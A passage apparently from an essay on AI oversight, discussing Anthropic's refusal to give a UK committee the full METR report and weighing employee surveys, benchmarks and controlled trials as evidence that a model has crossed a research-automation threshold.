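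Even experts close to METR have to accept much of this without checking it themselves. Cotra works there but was not part of the project, so she had to judge from the public version whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold.

Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, has also tried to see the evidence. He asked Anthropic for the full report on November 27, and the company refused on December 4. White (2026), the head of its UK and Ireland business, wrote that the missing material was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers, but accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work." Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by December 11. He argued that the reasons for not publishing the evidence did not justify keeping it from the committee.

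Anthropic's reason is plausible, since publishing better research methods could speed up the progress that worries METR. But confidential disclosure to officials would avoid most of that danger. Under a halt law, the people who decide would need a legal right to the evidence. If they depended on the developer's consent, a company that expected an unfavorable decision could refuse them access.

### Company judgment and exhausted tests

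Critics of the Opus 4.6 survey object that Anthropic was judging itself. Employees may own shares in the company, want to see their work released, or hesitate to give an answer that would cause trouble. The company also chose whom to ask, how to word the questions, and how much weight to give the answers.

Defenders can reply that once nearly every strong model passed the old tests, the results gave almost no information about which models could replace a researcher. People who work with a model every day have seen it lose track of a long project or misread a colleague's request, problems that no short task would have shown them.

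Both arguments turn on how likely employees would be to answer no if the model really had crossed the threshold. Suppose that the probability of a crossing was 10% before the survey, and that the staff of a company whose model had not crossed would all answer no 95% of the time. If they would also do so 20% of the time after a crossing, a unanimous no lowers the probability to about 2%:

(0.10 × 0.20) / (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 2%

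If loyalty or poor judgment raised that 20% to 80%, a unanimous no would lower the probability only to about 9%, while an exhausted test would leave it at 10%. The survey is more informative than the test at either figure, but at 80% it is far too weak to justify a release.

#### Evidence about self-reports

People's reports of how AI affects their own work depend heavily on what they are asked. In a survey by METR (2026), participants reported a median gain of 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work but 3 times in its speed. A company could therefore ask about value if it wanted a low figure, or about speed if it wanted to impress investors.

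Controlled trials are less open to this kind of choice but have become harder to run. METR (2026) reports that 30% to 50% of developers in a later trial withheld some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI, so the trial probably understated AI's benefit. Suppose AI makes developers 1.2 times as fast on work that would take 80 hours without it, and three times as fast on another 20 hours of work, which they withhold. The trial would measure a speedup of 1.2, but the overall speedup would be 100 / (80/1.2 + 20/3), or about 1.4.

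Regulators could also check staff reports against measured progress. Anthropic employees reported a fourfold productivity gain from Mythos, its strongest model in the spring. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls it very unlikely that AI was as useful as having every employee work four times as fast. Cotra's later calculation shows how to test such a figure. If labor and computing power contribute equally to research, a fourfold gain in labor makes training methods improve twice as fast (√4). If better methods and growing compute each supply half of overall progress, that progress becomes (2 + 1) / 2, or 1.5, times as fast. A much smaller measured acceleration would suggest that the employees had exaggerated.

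By November, employees were informally reporting a productivity gain of about 12 times. Cotra estimated from METR's findings that the true figure might be around 10, which is consistent with the self-reports. But her estimate is very uncertain, and even if employees can estimate their productivity accurately, they may not be able to judge when a model could replace a colleague.

Predictions that somebody can check would give better evidence on that question. Before a release, an outside body could anonymously ask employees whether the model will complete certain month-long research projects, and then have the model attempt them. If employees at several companies predicted the results well, regulators would have reason to trust their judgment when no test can settle the question. If they regularly underestimated new models, regulators should treat the threshold as crossed. Evaluators could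 also keep copies of old models and run each new, harder test on them. If Opus 4.6 passed a sound test of entry-level research work, all 16 employees would have been wrong.
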